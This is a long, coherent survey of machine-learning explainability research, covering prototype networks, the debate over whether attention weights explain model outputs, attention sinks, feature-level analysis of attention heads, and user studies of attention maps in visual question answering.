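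In the same studies, participants rated their own understanding at 3.7 out of 5 before the task and 3.8 after it, then lowered this to 3.5 when they saw their results. They said they would prefer a model without explanations only if it were more accurate, on average by 6.2 percentage points for low-risk uses such as naming birds and 10.9 points for high-risk uses such as driving. People evidently valued the explanations even though these often failed to help them spot mistakes, so asking only about preferences would make the explanations seem much more useful than they were in the tasks.

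### Good patches and good predictions

Davoodi and colleagues object that HIVE used the misleading rectangles, asked for ratings on fine scales that different people may read differently, and hid the scores that the network uses. In their own experiments, online workers who had passed a qualification test made simpler choices about six prototype networks, trained on birds, cars and a small set of dogs, cats and similar animals.

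In the first experiment, workers saw two prototypes at a time and accepted one, both or neither. In the second, they did the same with pairs of patches, each consisting of a prototype and its match in a new image, and accepted the pairs that showed the same concept. In the third, they saw the ten strongest matches for an image and predicted the network's label. ProtoTree took no part in the third experiment because its decisions have a different structure:

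| Network | Prototypes accepted | Matches accepted | Labels predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 65.5% | 40.4% | 96.0% |
| Deformable ProtoPNet | 60.3% | 35.0% | 89.9% |
| SPARROW | 51.8% | 36.7% | 85.4% |
| ProtoTree | 89.6% | 35.0% | not tested |
| TesNet | 95.2% | 43.0% | 92.9% |
| ProtoPool | 61.1% | 31.7% | 48.8% |

People liked the prototypes from TesNet and ProtoTree best. But the instructions told workers that a good patch contains relevant, identifying parts of the subject and nothing else. If a network relied on leaves, workers would have had to reject a prototype that accurately outlined the leaves, and would have accepted one that outlined the bird's breast instead. The first column therefore measures how plausible the prototypes looked, and a high figure doesn't mean that people understood anything about the network.

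Workers accepted fewer than half of each network's matches, even though the photographs contained no special noise and the researchers had picked the most important prototypes. This supports Hoffmann and colleagues' point under ordinary conditions. How low the figures really are is hard to judge, because nobody tested pairs that an expert had matched by hand. Workers may simply have been strict, since they also accepted only 30.6 per cent of the patches grouped together by ACE, a method for finding recurring concepts in images.

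The task on which ProtoPNet scored 96 per cent for simulatability was easier than it sounds. Each of the ten matches came with a confidence score and the number of the class it supported. If seven of the ten carried the number 17, a worker could answer "17" without looking at the patches. The researchers had also kept only images for which the ten strongest prototypes were enough to reproduce the network's decision.

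The third experiment shows that people can follow the last step, in which the network adds up its evidence. This part of ProtoPNet's explanation is true by construction. The experiment does not show that people could predict the label of a new photograph, which would require them to judge the similarities themselves. A version with grey squares in place of the patches would show how much the pictures contributed.

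Choosing images in this way hid another difference between the networks. Using only its ten strongest prototypes, ProtoPool reached the same decision as with all of them in just 12 per cent of cases. With its hundred strongest, it did so in 39 per cent. Ten matches would therefore give users a very incomplete account of most of ProtoPool's decisions, even if each match was clear.

### Predicting when a car will fail

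Prototypes can also explain agents, which are models that choose actions. Vamshi and Yang worked with an agent that drives a car in a simple computer game. They replaced the agent's last step with a Prototype-Wrapper Network, a design from 2023. The wrapper compares the agent's internal summary of the current scene with prototypes for each action, such as accelerating or turning left, and uses the similarities to choose an action.

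In the original design, people picked the prototypes by hand. Vamshi and Yang's program learns one vector for each action and then takes the real scene closest to it as the prototype, much as ProtoPNet ties its vectors to real patches. The car drove as well as the original agent, averaging 220.9 points compared with 219.6.

To see whether the prototypes help people, the researchers recruited two groups of 25. One group saw the prototypes. The other read only that the car had learned from millions of simulations and that no explanation was available. Everyone then rated, from 1 to 5, whether the car would drive safely in each of 20 scenes. Ten scenes came from the familiar game, where the car drove safely. The other ten came from an altered game with new types of road and red obstacles, and the car failed in all of them.

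The two groups gave similar ratings for the familiar scenes. For the new ones, the group without prototypes tended to overestimate the car's safety, while the group with prototypes came closer to the truth. Vamshi and Yang plot these ratings but give no averages or significance test when describing them, so it is hard to judge how reliable the difference is.

This study comes closer to measuring understanding than most, because participants had to predict how the car would behave in situations it had not been trained on. General distrust of the car can't easily explain the result, since it should have lowered the ratings for familiar scenes too. But the car failed in every unfamiliar scene and was safe in every familiar one. People who had seen the prototypes knew what the normal game looked like, and may have followed the simple rule that unfamiliar scenes are dangerous.

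The rule is sensible and could be useful to a safety driver, but people can follow it without knowing anything about how the car chooses between braking and steering. To test whether the prototypes taught people more than this rule, the researchers could add strange scenes that the car handles well and ordinary scenes in which it crashes.

Participants also rated how well the prototypes represented the car's actions. Hand-picked prototypes scored slightly higher, except for acceleration, where the two kinds scored about the same. These ratings measure how fitting people found the prototypes, and someone could give a high rating to a picture of a left-hand bend without being able to say when the car would miss the turn.

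### Prototypes from an image generator

All the networks so far need special training, and their prototypes come from real data. ProDG, the method of Borycki and colleagues, works with a finished classifier and makes up its own prototypes. It first recombines the classifier's features into new ones, each of which should stand for a single visual concept. Then it adjusts the input of an image generator until the generator's pictures activate one of the new features and hardly any of the others. The researchers measure this with a ratio they call purity:

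$$\text{purity} = \frac{z_c}{\sqrt{\sum_i z_i^2}}$$

Here $z_c$ is the activation of the chosen feature at the place where it is strongest, and the sum runs over all the features at that place. The purity is 1 if only the chosen feature is active there, and about 0.71 if a second feature is equally active.

The recombination is a rotation, and the program undoes it in the classifier's last layer, so every label stays the same. This guarantees that the method doesn't alter the classifier. Borycki and colleagues present it as a mathematical guarantee of faithfulness, but any rotation would leave the labels unchanged, even a random one whose features meant nothing to anybody. The unchanged labels therefore don't show that the generated pictures explain them correctly. The generator may also add details unrelated to the feature. If it always produces robins among leaves, a picture for a feature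 that responds only to red breasts will contain leaves as well.

The user study mostly collected ratings and preferences. Participants judged how similar the prototypes were to the input, whether they could find the same features in it, and how coherent a row of prototypes looked. They also ranked ProDG against EPIC and InfoDisent, two methods that take their prototypes from real images. ProDG had an average rank of 1.85 (1 is best), InfoDisent 1.95 and EPIC 2.20. Borycki and colleagues report a significant difference between ProDG and InfoDisent but none between ProDG and EPIC. This can't be right, because the test applies the same threshold to every gap, and ProDG's gap with EPIC is more than three times as large as its gap with InfoDisent.

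In one task that had a correct answer, participants saw two sets of prototypes, one from classes that the input had strongly activated and one from random classes, and chose the set that matched the input better. On ImageNet, they were right 73 per cent of the time with ProDG, 59 per cent with InfoDisent and 57 per cent with EPIC, where guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time.

So the generated pictures are related to the input. But a person can pass this test by noticing that the photograph shows a tortoise and that one set of pictures looks like tortoises. They don't need to know which features of a tortoise the classifier uses or how it would classify a tortoise on a road. The task is a better measure than the ratings, but it still tests whether people can match pictures more than whether they understand the classifier.

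### Would prototypes work better for tables?

Karolczak and Stefanowski think researchers have neglected prototypes for tabular data, such as loan applications or medical records. Most explanations of models for such data list how much each column contributed. Non-experts have to weigh dozens of these numbers against one another, which they argue takes too much effort. Karolczak and Stefanowski accept the idea, from prototype theory in psychology, that people classify things by comparing them with typical cases. A good prototype would therefore let users grasp a decision quickly and save careful analysis for cases that look wrong.

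Karolczak and Stefanowski don't always recommend using whole rows of a table as prototypes. People recognise a photograph at a glance, but they have to read a row with 500 columns one value at a time and soon forget the beginning. Showing the rows of real patients or borrowers would also put their privacy at risk. Karolczak and Stefanowski prefer partial prototypes, which set limits on the values of a few columns. For example, "financial instability" covers incomes of \$15,000 to \$25,000 together with debts above \$5,000.

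Such a prototype would avoid the main weakness of image patches, which is that a visitor shown a robin's breast can't tell whether its colour, its shape or an invisible mark produced the match. A borrower who sees "income from \$15,000 to \$25,000" knows which feature matters and within what range. If the network really uses these limits, she can work out that an income of \$30,000 would take her out of the group.

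But the advantage seems to come from the named columns and explicit limits, which make the prototype much like an if-then rule. Karolczak and Stefanowski leave rules out of their main comparison, partly because long lists of them can overwhelm users. A long list of partial prototypes, such as the 2,000 in ProtoPNet, could overwhelm users too. To show that prototypes suit people better than rules, researchers would have to give people the same limits in both forms and compare what they can predict from each.

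Karolczak and Stefanowski expect that a prototype which doesn't fit a case will startle users and make them think. In HIVE, however, people believed 54 per cent of ProtoPNet's wrong predictions, so the mismatches often failed to alert them. Those participants weren't bird experts and may have had no firm idea of what a species should look like. It is reasonable to hope that a loan officer who has seen thousands of applications might notice a bad match at once. But that helps only if the mismatch is visible, and in the JPEG experiment the explanations looked right to everyone.

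Karolczak and Stefanowski concede that the mental benefits they describe remain largely unproven in demanding practical settings. They also point out that nobody has built a general network that finds partial prototypes in tables by itself. Existing attempts serve narrow purposes such as survival analysis or depend on people to define the concepts. Karolczak and Stefanowski offer no experiment of their own. Hase and Bansal included prototypes in their tests with income records, but those prototypes were whole cases. Karolczak and Stefanowski make a good case for building networks that find partial prototypes in tables, but only a test with changed applications could show whether a loan officer would understand one better than a short list of rules.

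## Does an attention map show why a model gave its answer?

Prototype networks need special training, but most current language models and many image classifiers already compute attention weights, so anyone with the model file can draw an attention map from numbers the model used. *A General Survey on Attention Mechanisms in Deep Learning* (2022) reports that researchers dispute the usual interpretation of these weights, which is that they directly indicate which parts of the input matter most to the model. The dispute began in 2019 with small models that classified texts, and much of it concerns how models use the weights in their calculations.

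### A score, a share and a sum

A head is the part of a model that computes one set of attention weights. Suppose a model has to decide whether the two-word film review "utterly dull" is negative. The model has already turned each word into a vector.

The head first gives each word a score. It compares one list of numbers, the query, with another list for each word, the key. The score is high when the query and the key have large numbers in the same places. A function called softmax then turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, just as a classifier turns its scores into probabilities. Finally, the head multiplies a third list for each word, the value, by that word's weight and adds up the results:

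$$s_j = \frac{q \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}, \qquad \alpha_j = \frac{e^{s_j}}{\sum_m e^{s_m}}, \qquad y = \sum_j \alpha_j v_j$$

Here $q$ is the query, $k_j$ and $v_j$ are the key and value of word $j$, $d$ is the length of the query, $\alpha_j$ is the attention weight and $y$ is the output. (Some models compute the score differently, but the other two steps are the same.) If each value were a single number, with higher numbers counting towards "negative", the calculation might be:

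| Word | Score | Weight | Value | Weight times value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| utterly | 2.2 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| dull | 0 | 0.1 | 3 | 0.30 |

An attention map accurately shows the weights and nothing else, so "utterly" is bright and "dull" is faint. But "dull" contributes 0.30 of the total of 0.39, more than three quarters, so a reader who uses the map to find the word that contributed most to the answer will wrongly pick "utterly".

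### Different maps, same answer

*Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) tested whether attention weights explain a model's outputs. Jain and Wallace argued that if the weights do explain the outputs, they should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and changing them should change the output. Their main models used a recurrent network, which reads a text word by word in both directions, followed by one attention step. They trained these models on twelve tasks, including classifying film reviews, answering questions and judging whether one sentence follows from another.

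They first compared the attention weights with each word's gradient, which some saliency maps use. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is the share of word pairs that both measures rank in the same order minus the share that they rank in opposite orders. For IMDB film reviews, tau averaged 0.37 with a recurrent network, so the two measures agreed on a little over two thirds of the pairs. With a simpler model, which computes each word's vector without looking at the other words, tau was about 0.65. Across all the tasks, the averages ran from 0.08 to 0.47 for recurrent networks and from 0.48 to 0.84 for the simpler model.

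Gradients are not a perfect standard, as Jain and Wallace admit, and a long review contains many unimportant words whose order hardly matters but still affects tau. They reply that gradients agreed much better with the effect of deleting one word at a time than attention agreed with either measure. Noise from unimportant words should have lowered all these figures alike. They do not settle whether attention correctly picks out the few most important words and ranks only the rest badly.

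In the second test, Jain and Wallace changed only the attention weights. They shuffled the weights among the words 100 times, and also searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while leaving the output almost unchanged. The model gave one review, which called a film a waste of time, a 0.01 probability of being positive. The original map highlighted "waste", but they found another set of weights that highlighted "was" and gave the same probability. Shuffling the weights typically moved the output by only 0.006.

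Jain and Wallace found such alternatives for many texts. An exception was a model that recognised diabetes from hospital records, whose output changed a great deal when they shuffled the attention weights. They suggest that a few words in such a record are enough to show whether the patient has diabetes, so the model's answer depends on giving those words enough weight.

### An explanation or the only explanation?

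Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accept the weak correlations but reject the conclusion that Jain and Wallace draw from the altered weights. A model learns its attention weights together with its other parameters, but Jain and Wallace replaced only the attention weights. They also searched for new weights separately for each text. An average IMDB review has 179 tokens (words or pieces of words), and the model combines them into a single number, so many combinations of weights can be expected to give the same result. To show that a model could work with the altered weights, someone would have to train one that produces them for every text.

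Wiegreffe and Pinter trained such models for four tasks. Training minimised

$$\mathrm{TVD}(\hat{y}_a, \hat{y}_b) - \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\alpha_a \parallel \alpha_b)$$

where the first term measures how far the new model's outputs are from the original's, the second how far apart their attention weights are, and $\lambda$ sets how much the second counts. The new models matched the original outputs closely with quite different weights. But it was harder than the earlier search had suggested, because the outputs drifted further from the originals for the same change in the weights.

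They then tested whether the weights contain useful information about the words. They trained a simple model that looks at each word without its neighbours and combines the words using weights that another model has supplied. The scores below are F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1 and combine how many positive cases a model finds with how many of its positive answers are right:

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | Film sentences | IMDB reviews |
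|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights for all words | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple model itself | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original recurrent network | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Network trained to have different weights | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The simple model did better with the original weights than with equal weights or weights it learned itself. The weights from the altered networks were much less useful, except on the anaemia data. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that attention weights learned in ordinary training contain real information about which words matter.

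This shows that the weights are not arbitrary, but not that they explain the recurrent network's answers. A weight on "dull" can help a second model because the word is informative in film reviews, regardless of how the first model used it. The altered network for IMDB scored 0.905 at classifying reviews, about the same as the original's 0.902, even though using its weights as a guide hurt the simple model's performance. Accuracy alone therefore can't show which kind of map a network will produce, although nothing in ordinary training favors such a strange one.

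Wiegreffe and Pinter also found that some tasks hardly need attention. When they trained networks with equal weights for every word, the score for sorting business news from world news fell only from 0.964 to 0.960. Researchers therefore can't learn much about attention in general by shuffling the weights in a task like that.

"Attention is not not Explanation" argues that attention can provide an explanation without providing the only one, so a second explanation doesn't make the first false or meaningless. Whether attention explains anything then depends on whether a user wants a plausible account or a faithful one. The paper concedes that its results should worry anyone who wants "one true, faithful interpretation".

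### Removing the words with the largest weights

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, used an easier test of attention. They examined whether the weights show which vectors matter to the steps that follow, without considering the original words. They set some of the weights to zero, rescaled the others to add up to 1 again, and checked whether the model's decision changed. Their models sorted questions into ten topics or predicted review ratings.

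Serrano and Smith found that removing the item with the largest attention weight usually had more effect than removing a random one. But in the great majority of cases it didn't change the decision, even in models that spread their attention over ten or fewer sentences. They then removed items one by one until the decision changed, starting either with the largest weights or with the items whose weights had the largest gradients. In every model that mixed words with their context, the gradient order needed fewer removals at least 1.6 times as often as the attention order did. In some models, the decision changed only after they had removed a large share of several hundred words, so any list of the responsible words would be too long to help a reader.

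The rescaling affects what this test measures. In the invented review, removing "utterly" would give "dull" the full weight of 1 and raise the output from 0.39 to 3, while removing "dull" would only lower it to 0.1. "Utterly" contributed less to the output, but removing it has the larger effect because its high weight had left little for "dull". The map therefore gives the most weight to the word whose removal would change the output more, even though the other word contributed most of the 0.39. Either word could be said to have mattered most, and a map doesn't show which of these two meanings applies to its weights.

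### A map of positions

The title *Attention is not Explanation* is too strong. The weights have some connection with the answers, since the simple model benefited from them and removing the top item had more effect than removing a random one. But the usual reading of a map, that the brightest words produced the answer, doesn't hold for recurrent networks. None of the three papers supports it, and the removal tests are direct evidence against it.

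Wiegreffe and Pinter are right that a model's answer can have more than one explanation. If a review calls a film dull and also says the acting is terrible, either remark might be enough for "negative", and a map that highlights only one of them is incomplete but not false. The review with "waste" and "was" is different because "was" is no reason to think a film is bad. Jain and Wallace suspect that the recurrent network had already mixed information from different words before attention was applied. The vector at "was" may therefore contain much of the information from "waste", so weight on either can lead to the same answer. Both maps could then be accurate about positions in the network, but the one that highlights "was" would mislead anyone who reads it as a map of words.

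This also explains why attention maps work better in some models. In Jain and Wallace's simpler model, each vector depends only on its own word, and attention agreed much more closely with gradients. When Serrano and Smith removed the part of their models that mixes in context, it took far fewer removals to change the decision, and attention ranked items about as well as gradients or better. Even then, combining the weights with the gradients often worked better than using the weights alone.

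### From one map to 144

Transformers have since replaced recurrent networks in most work on language. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) points out that the earlier debate relied largely on classifiers, while current language models generate text one token at a time. The 2019 figures therefore may not apply to these models, but the mixing problem still does, and transformers introduce others.

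*Attention is Not Only a Weight* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2020) studies a version of BERT that has 12 layers with 12 heads each, and so produces 144 attention maps for every text. Each map gives every token a weight for every other token, which makes more than two million weights for a text of 128 tokens. To show a user one picture, a researcher has to choose a head or average several. If one head gives large weights to the robin's breast and another to the leaves, their average highlights both, even if later layers use only one of the two.

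Each layer also mixes information between tokens. After the first layer, the vector at the robin's breast contains information from the patches around it. A map from the tenth layer shows weights on vectors that nine layers have mixed.

The size of the value vectors matters too, as in the "utterly dull" example. Kobayashi and colleagues therefore multiplied each attention weight by the length of the vector it scales. They ran BERT on 992 extracts from Wikipedia. Judged by weights alone, BERT seemed to concentrate on full stops, commas and the special markers that begin and separate passages. With the lengths included, these tokens contributed little. Larger weights on the marker between passages tended to go with shorter vectors (rank correlation −0.69). This helps explain an earlier finding that changing the large weights on that marker hardly affected BERT's predictions.

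In BERT, rarer words tended to have longer vectors, with a rank correlation of 0.75, but rarity had almost no relation to attention weight. BERT apparently gives less influence to common words such as "the" by shortening their vectors, which an ordinary attention map can't show.

Including the lengths fixes the kind of error in the worked example, but not every error. If one word adds 3 to a score and another adds −3, both look important even though they cancel out. The length also doesn't show which earlier tokens the vector came from.

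### Large weights that carry little content

The markers in BERT are an early example of what researchers now call attention sinks, positions that receive a large share of the attention weight but carry little meaning. In language models, the first token is often a sink regardless of what it is, and according to *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (2026), sinks appear even in sequences of random tokens.

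*Sink-Aware Pruning for Diffusion Language Models* (2026) gives an explanation that it credits to Xiao and others. Softmax makes the weights add up to 1, so a head can't give every token a weight near zero when nothing in the text is a good match. The spare weight goes to the first tokens because every later token can attend to them. A sink with a small value vector then works rather like "utterly" in the example, adding almost nothing itself while keeping the weights of the other words low. That would also explain why removing sinks can badly damage an ordinary language model even though they carry little content.

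*The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* finds that in Llama-2-7B, the attention weight on the first token jumps at around the second layer, where the internal vector for that token becomes much longer. The paper attributes the jump, which creates an "attention sink", to the longer vector, though the timing alone doesn't prove this. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) traces the sink in GPT-2 to several components, but notes that other models have sinks despite lacking one or another of these components. It concludes that no single mechanism produces all attention sinks.

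Sinks can dominate an attention map and hide everything else. Deleting them and rescaling the rest could help, but it is hard to know what to delete. *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks* (2025) finds further, weaker sinks that appear in the middle layers of models from 11 families and last for varying numbers of layers. Vision transformers also have sinks, sometimes on particular patches of the image. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (2026) reports that some researchers regard these as by-products, while others think they collect information about the whole image and pass it on. Sinks that look the same on a map can come from different computations. If the reserve's classifier gave a large weight to a patch of empty sky, a visitor would probably conclude that the model recognises robins by the sky. But the patch might only be absorbing spare weight, or it might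 hold a summary of the whole photograph, including the bird.

### Why a head attends where it does

An attention head attends from one token to another when it gives the second a large weight in computing the new vector for the first. The pattern of these weights can look the same whether a model succeeds or fails. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) examined prompts that told a language model not to use a certain word. In cases with a strong pull towards the word, its mention in the instruction received an average weight of 0.011 when the model used it anyway and 0.012 when the model avoided it. The words "Do not" received 0.006 either way. These are averages over many heads and layers, so they could hide a difference in a few heads, but an averaged map would not warn a user of the failure.

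*Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) describes how researchers have moved from looking at attention to altering it, partly because of such problems. Some also try to explain the attention weights themselves. In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model from Anthropic, where they work. The model completes the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". An attention map would show a link from the second "Aunt" back to "Sally". The researchers don't consider this a useful explanation, because it doesn't show why the attention head attended to "Sally" rather than another word.

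Their method uses sparse autoencoders to write the vector at each position as a sum of features. Since the score comes from multiplying a query by a key, it splits into a sum over pairs of features:

$$s = \sum_{i}\sum_{j} a_i\, b_j\, M_{ij} + \text{remainder}$$

Here $a_i$ is the strength of feature $i$ at the position the head attends from, $b_j$ is the strength of feature $j$ at the position it attends to, and $M_{ij}$ is a number from the head's weights that sets how much the pair raises or lowers the score. The remainder covers constants and whatever the features don't capture. The largest terms for "Sally" suggested that the heads respond to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular.

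Kamath and colleagues tested this by suppressing the features for names of aunts and uncles at the word "Sally", but only where the attention heads compute their scores. They did this in roughly 3 to 10 per cent of the model's heads. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted common names for aunts instead. This is much better evidence than the map, because the researchers changed the proposed cause and saw the predicted change in the output. They probably needed to alter so many heads because later heads compensate when earlier ones stop attending. An engineer who switched off a single head and saw no change could wrongly conclude that the head did nothing.

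The method can also reveal a mechanism that researchers did not expect. The model answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. Some heads attend from the colour to "banana" when the two fit, and others do so when they don't. Strengthening a "red" feature and weakening a "yellow" one in these heads' attention scores changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". The researchers had expected the model to work out the banana's colour and compare it with the colour in the question, but they found no clear evidence of this.

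Researchers can trace such explanations back only so far. In a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, attention heads attended to the right option because of features that mark a correct answer. The researchers traced those features back to others for 1945 and for the end of the war, but could not work out the mechanism in more detail.

*Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) tests a related method on a case with a known answer. The researchers trained a single attention head to find an item in a list by two properties built into the data. The method recovered the directions in which the head stored the two properties. When the researchers swapped both properties between two items, all the attention moved from the first item to the second. Swapping the same number of random directions moved much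 less attention. But the method finds only features that researchers have thought to define, and it became unreliable when the head had too little room to store the two properties separately.

*Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025) points out that a score can also depend on very many pairs of features, and that the features that draw a head's attention to a token may differ from the ones it passes on. For example, a head could attend to "Sally" because it is a name and pass on that it is a woman's name. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) tries to reduce the number of links by training models further until their attention becomes sparse.

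None of this fully explains the weights, because each token's weight also depends on the other tokens' scores. If the review had contained a third word with a score of 3, the weight on "utterly" would have fallen from 0.9 to 0.3, even though its own score stayed the same. Kamath and colleagues can list the features that raise or lower a score, but they have to search by hand for the ones that gave one token more weight than the others.

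### One head at a time

In *HeadVis*, a study of the same model, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) examine what a single head does across many kinds of text. One head had seemed to measure line length, because it attends from each line break to an earlier one. A wider search showed that it also links the pieces of long words and the two parts of years, which the model splits into pieces such as "1" and "776". The researchers then varied the year in one sentence and found that the head attends strongly only for the years 1000 to 1986. Neither the attention patterns nor the lists of features had revealed this limit.

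The heads that pick the answer to multiple-choice questions were harder to label. Luger and colleagues looked at one and found no multiple-choice questions among the texts where it was most active. Their best guess is that it helps the model repeat relevant content from earlier in a text, and that choosing an answer is one case of this. They don't have a description precise enough to test on every text.

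A third head often attended between places and people. The researchers guessed that it singles out things that don't belong together. To test this, they wrote 185 sentences, each claiming that five cities were in one country when one of them was not. In 98 per cent of the sentences, the head attended from the country more to the foreign city than to any of the others. On ordinary text the pattern was much less clear, and some of the head's examples had nothing to do with places.

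One of those examples shows how little the words on an attention map may reveal. In a text about a trip to Zambia, the head attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to the word "a" in an unrelated phrase, with a weight of 0.87. An earlier head had copied information about Zambia to that "a" from the name of a Zambian charity. When the researchers replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the weight fell to 0.08, as their hypothesis predicted. The median weight for the other 51 African countries was 0.27, higher than for Zambia but far below 0.87, so something about Ivory Coast or the wording must also matter.

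In this case, Luger and colleagues measured only where the head attended, and did not report whether the model's next word changed. Someone investigating a classifier would need to check both attention and output. Suppose the reserve's classifier is a Vision Transformer, and the engineer finds a head that gives large weights to leaves whenever there is a robin. She can replace the leaves with snow and see whether the weights and the label change. If the weights move elsewhere but the label is still "robin", she has learned something about the head, but all she has learned about the label is that it didn't depend on the leaves in that photograph.

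## Do people predict a model better when they see its attention?

An attention map that only partly explains a model could still help people predict what the model will do. If the reserve's classifier tended to be wrong when its attention was not on the bird, a visitor could learn to doubt those labels without knowing how attention is computed. Several research groups have tested this with visual question answering, in which a model gives a short answer to a question about a picture, such as "What color is the umbrella?"

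### Fifty pictures with feedback

In *Do Explanations make VQA Models more Predictable to a Human?*, Chandrasekaran, Prabhu and colleagues (2018) asked 280 online workers to predict either whether a model would correctly answer a question about a picture or which of 1,000 possible answers it would give. Each worker saw the same question with 100 different pictures, 50 for practice and 50 for the test. During practice, some workers learned after each prediction how the model had done.

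For the second task, the researchers paired questions with random pictures, so a worker might have to predict what color the model would give for an umbrella that wasn't there. The model answers such questions anyway, often with the most prominent color in the picture. These questions have no right answer to work out, so workers gain little by projecting their own beliefs onto the model.

| Correct predictions | Whether the model is right | Its exact answer |
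|---|---|---|
| Always giving the best single guess for the task or question | 58.3% | 31.4% |
| Workers without feedback | 62.7% | 21.3% |
| Workers with feedback | 75.8% | 51.1% |

Feedback helped workers predict the model much better, but none of the explanations made a statistically significant difference, whether workers saw them with feedback, without feedback, or only during practice. Some workers saw an attention map over the picture and the words of the question. Others saw a GradCAM saliency map, or bars showing the model's confidence in its top five answers (without the answers).

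The feedback was itself a set of examples, and workers learned the model's habits from it. For instance, they learned that the model nearly always answers "no" to "Is it raining?" and gives the time as "daytime" rather than a clock time. This resembles what the volunteer learned from his table. The question stayed the same from practice to test, so the results don't show whether workers could have predicted answers to a new one.

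The groups were too small to rule out a modest benefit from the maps. *It Takes Two to Tango* (Chandrasekaran, Yadav and colleagues, 2017), an earlier version of the work, had two people for each of seven questions in each condition, or 14 people and 700 test answers per group. Even if everyone had been equally skilled, the difference between two such groups would have a margin of error of 4 or 5 percentage points in the first task.

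At least one kind of map probably contained useful information. A small network given the question and the GradCAM map predicted the model's failures with 73 per cent accuracy, compared with 65 per cent for one given the question and ordinary image features. But the GradCAM network had a large training set, while the workers had 50 pictures. When Chandrasekaran and colleagues tried the tasks themselves, they found it easy to see patterns in the explanations that weren't there.

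### When the map looks right

In *Generating and Evaluating Explanations of Attended and Error-Inducing Input Regions*, Ray, Cogswell and colleagues (2021) found that attention maps averaged over all the heads in a transformer's last layer did not help people predict whether it would answer correctly. Participants, who earned a bonus for accuracy, were right 57.18 per cent of the time without explanations and 56.87 per cent with the maps.

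To find out why, the researchers compared each attention map with a record of where people had looked to answer the same question. They called a map relevant if it ranked the regions of the picture in an order similar to that of the human record. The more relevant the maps were, the more often participants expected the model to be right. This fits Yang, Folke and Shafto's theory that people interpret a map by comparing it with what they would have pointed to themselves.

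However, relevance hardly differed between right and wrong answers, averaging 0.32 when the model was right and 0.31 when it was wrong. In one case, the model was asked what kind of truck a picture showed. The map highlighted the truck, but the model answered "pickup" when it was a dump truck. The model has to use the truck to answer correctly, but using it doesn't guarantee a right answer. Similarly, a visitor who sees a map that is bright over the robin can't tell from it whether the label will be "robin" or "sparrow".

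Ray and colleagues therefore added a second picture, the error map. They trained another network to predict when the first would fail, and used GradCAM to highlight the regions that contributed to a prediction of failure. If the attention map and the error map both highlight the truck, the user has a reason to expect a mistake.

They also replaced the averaged attention map. One group saw the map from a single attention head, chosen because its relevance differed most between right and wrong answers. Another saw a map from a network trained to imitate where people look.

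| Correct predictions | All questions | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 57.2% | 64.0% | 49.3% |
| Averaged attention map | 56.9% | 63.2% | 49.6% |
| Single-head attention map and error map | 60.0% | 59.5% | 60.4% |
| Human-like attention map and error map | 60.1% | 65.2% | 55.1% |

Over all the questions, the gain was about 3 percentage points, although the paper claims a 30 per cent improvement. No group saw the old attention map with an error map, so the table doesn't show how much of the gain came from the error maps. The gain also depends on how often the model fails. The figures imply that the model was wrong on roughly half the questions. If it had been right on 90 per cent of them, people without explanations would have scored about 63 per cent, those with the single-head map and error map about 60, and those with the human-like map and error map about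 64.

An error map comes from a different network, so it doesn't describe how the model reached its answer. That network predicted failures with about 70 per cent accuracy, so people would probably have done better if the researchers had told them its prediction. Ray and colleagues acknowledge that they were aiming for helpfulness, not faithfulness. They describe a fake map that is bright in the center when the second network predicts success and random when it predicts failure. The fake map scored 14.5 on their automatic measure of helpfulness, compared with 3.9 for their best real attention map. It is a real example of the program Jacovi and Goldberg imagined, whose highlights help users without explaining anything.

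### Two studies in which maps seemed to help

*A Study on Multimodal and Interactive Explanations for Visual Question Answering* (Alipour, Schulze and colleagues, 2020) found more favorable results. It divided 90 people into six groups of 15. A control group saw no explanations, one group saw attention maps, and the rest saw other displays or combinations. Everyone predicted whether the model would be right and then saw its answers. All the groups with explanations predicted better overall than the control group, but the difference was statistically significant only for questions the model got wrong.

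Practice can't explain the attention group's better predictions, because the control group completed more trials in sessions of up to an hour, about 275 per person compared with 122. People with maps therefore spent much longer on each trial, and they had to rate the map's helpfulness before predicting. They may have done better because they thought harder about the picture and the question. The researchers also appear to have treated each trial as independent, although the same 90 people produced all 10,513 of them. This would make the differences look more certain than they are.

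Helpfulness ratings were a poor guide to when a map could be trusted. People who found an explanation more helpful made better predictions when the model was right, but worse ones when it was wrong. People may rate a map as helpful because it highlights the region they had in mind, which would explain this pattern.

One group could also redraw the attention map. The program multiplied the image features by the new map and the model answered again, so people could see how the change affected its answer. This group became more confident than the others, but its predictions from the original maps were less accurate on average. Alipour and colleagues suggest that several rounds of redrawing might work better than one.

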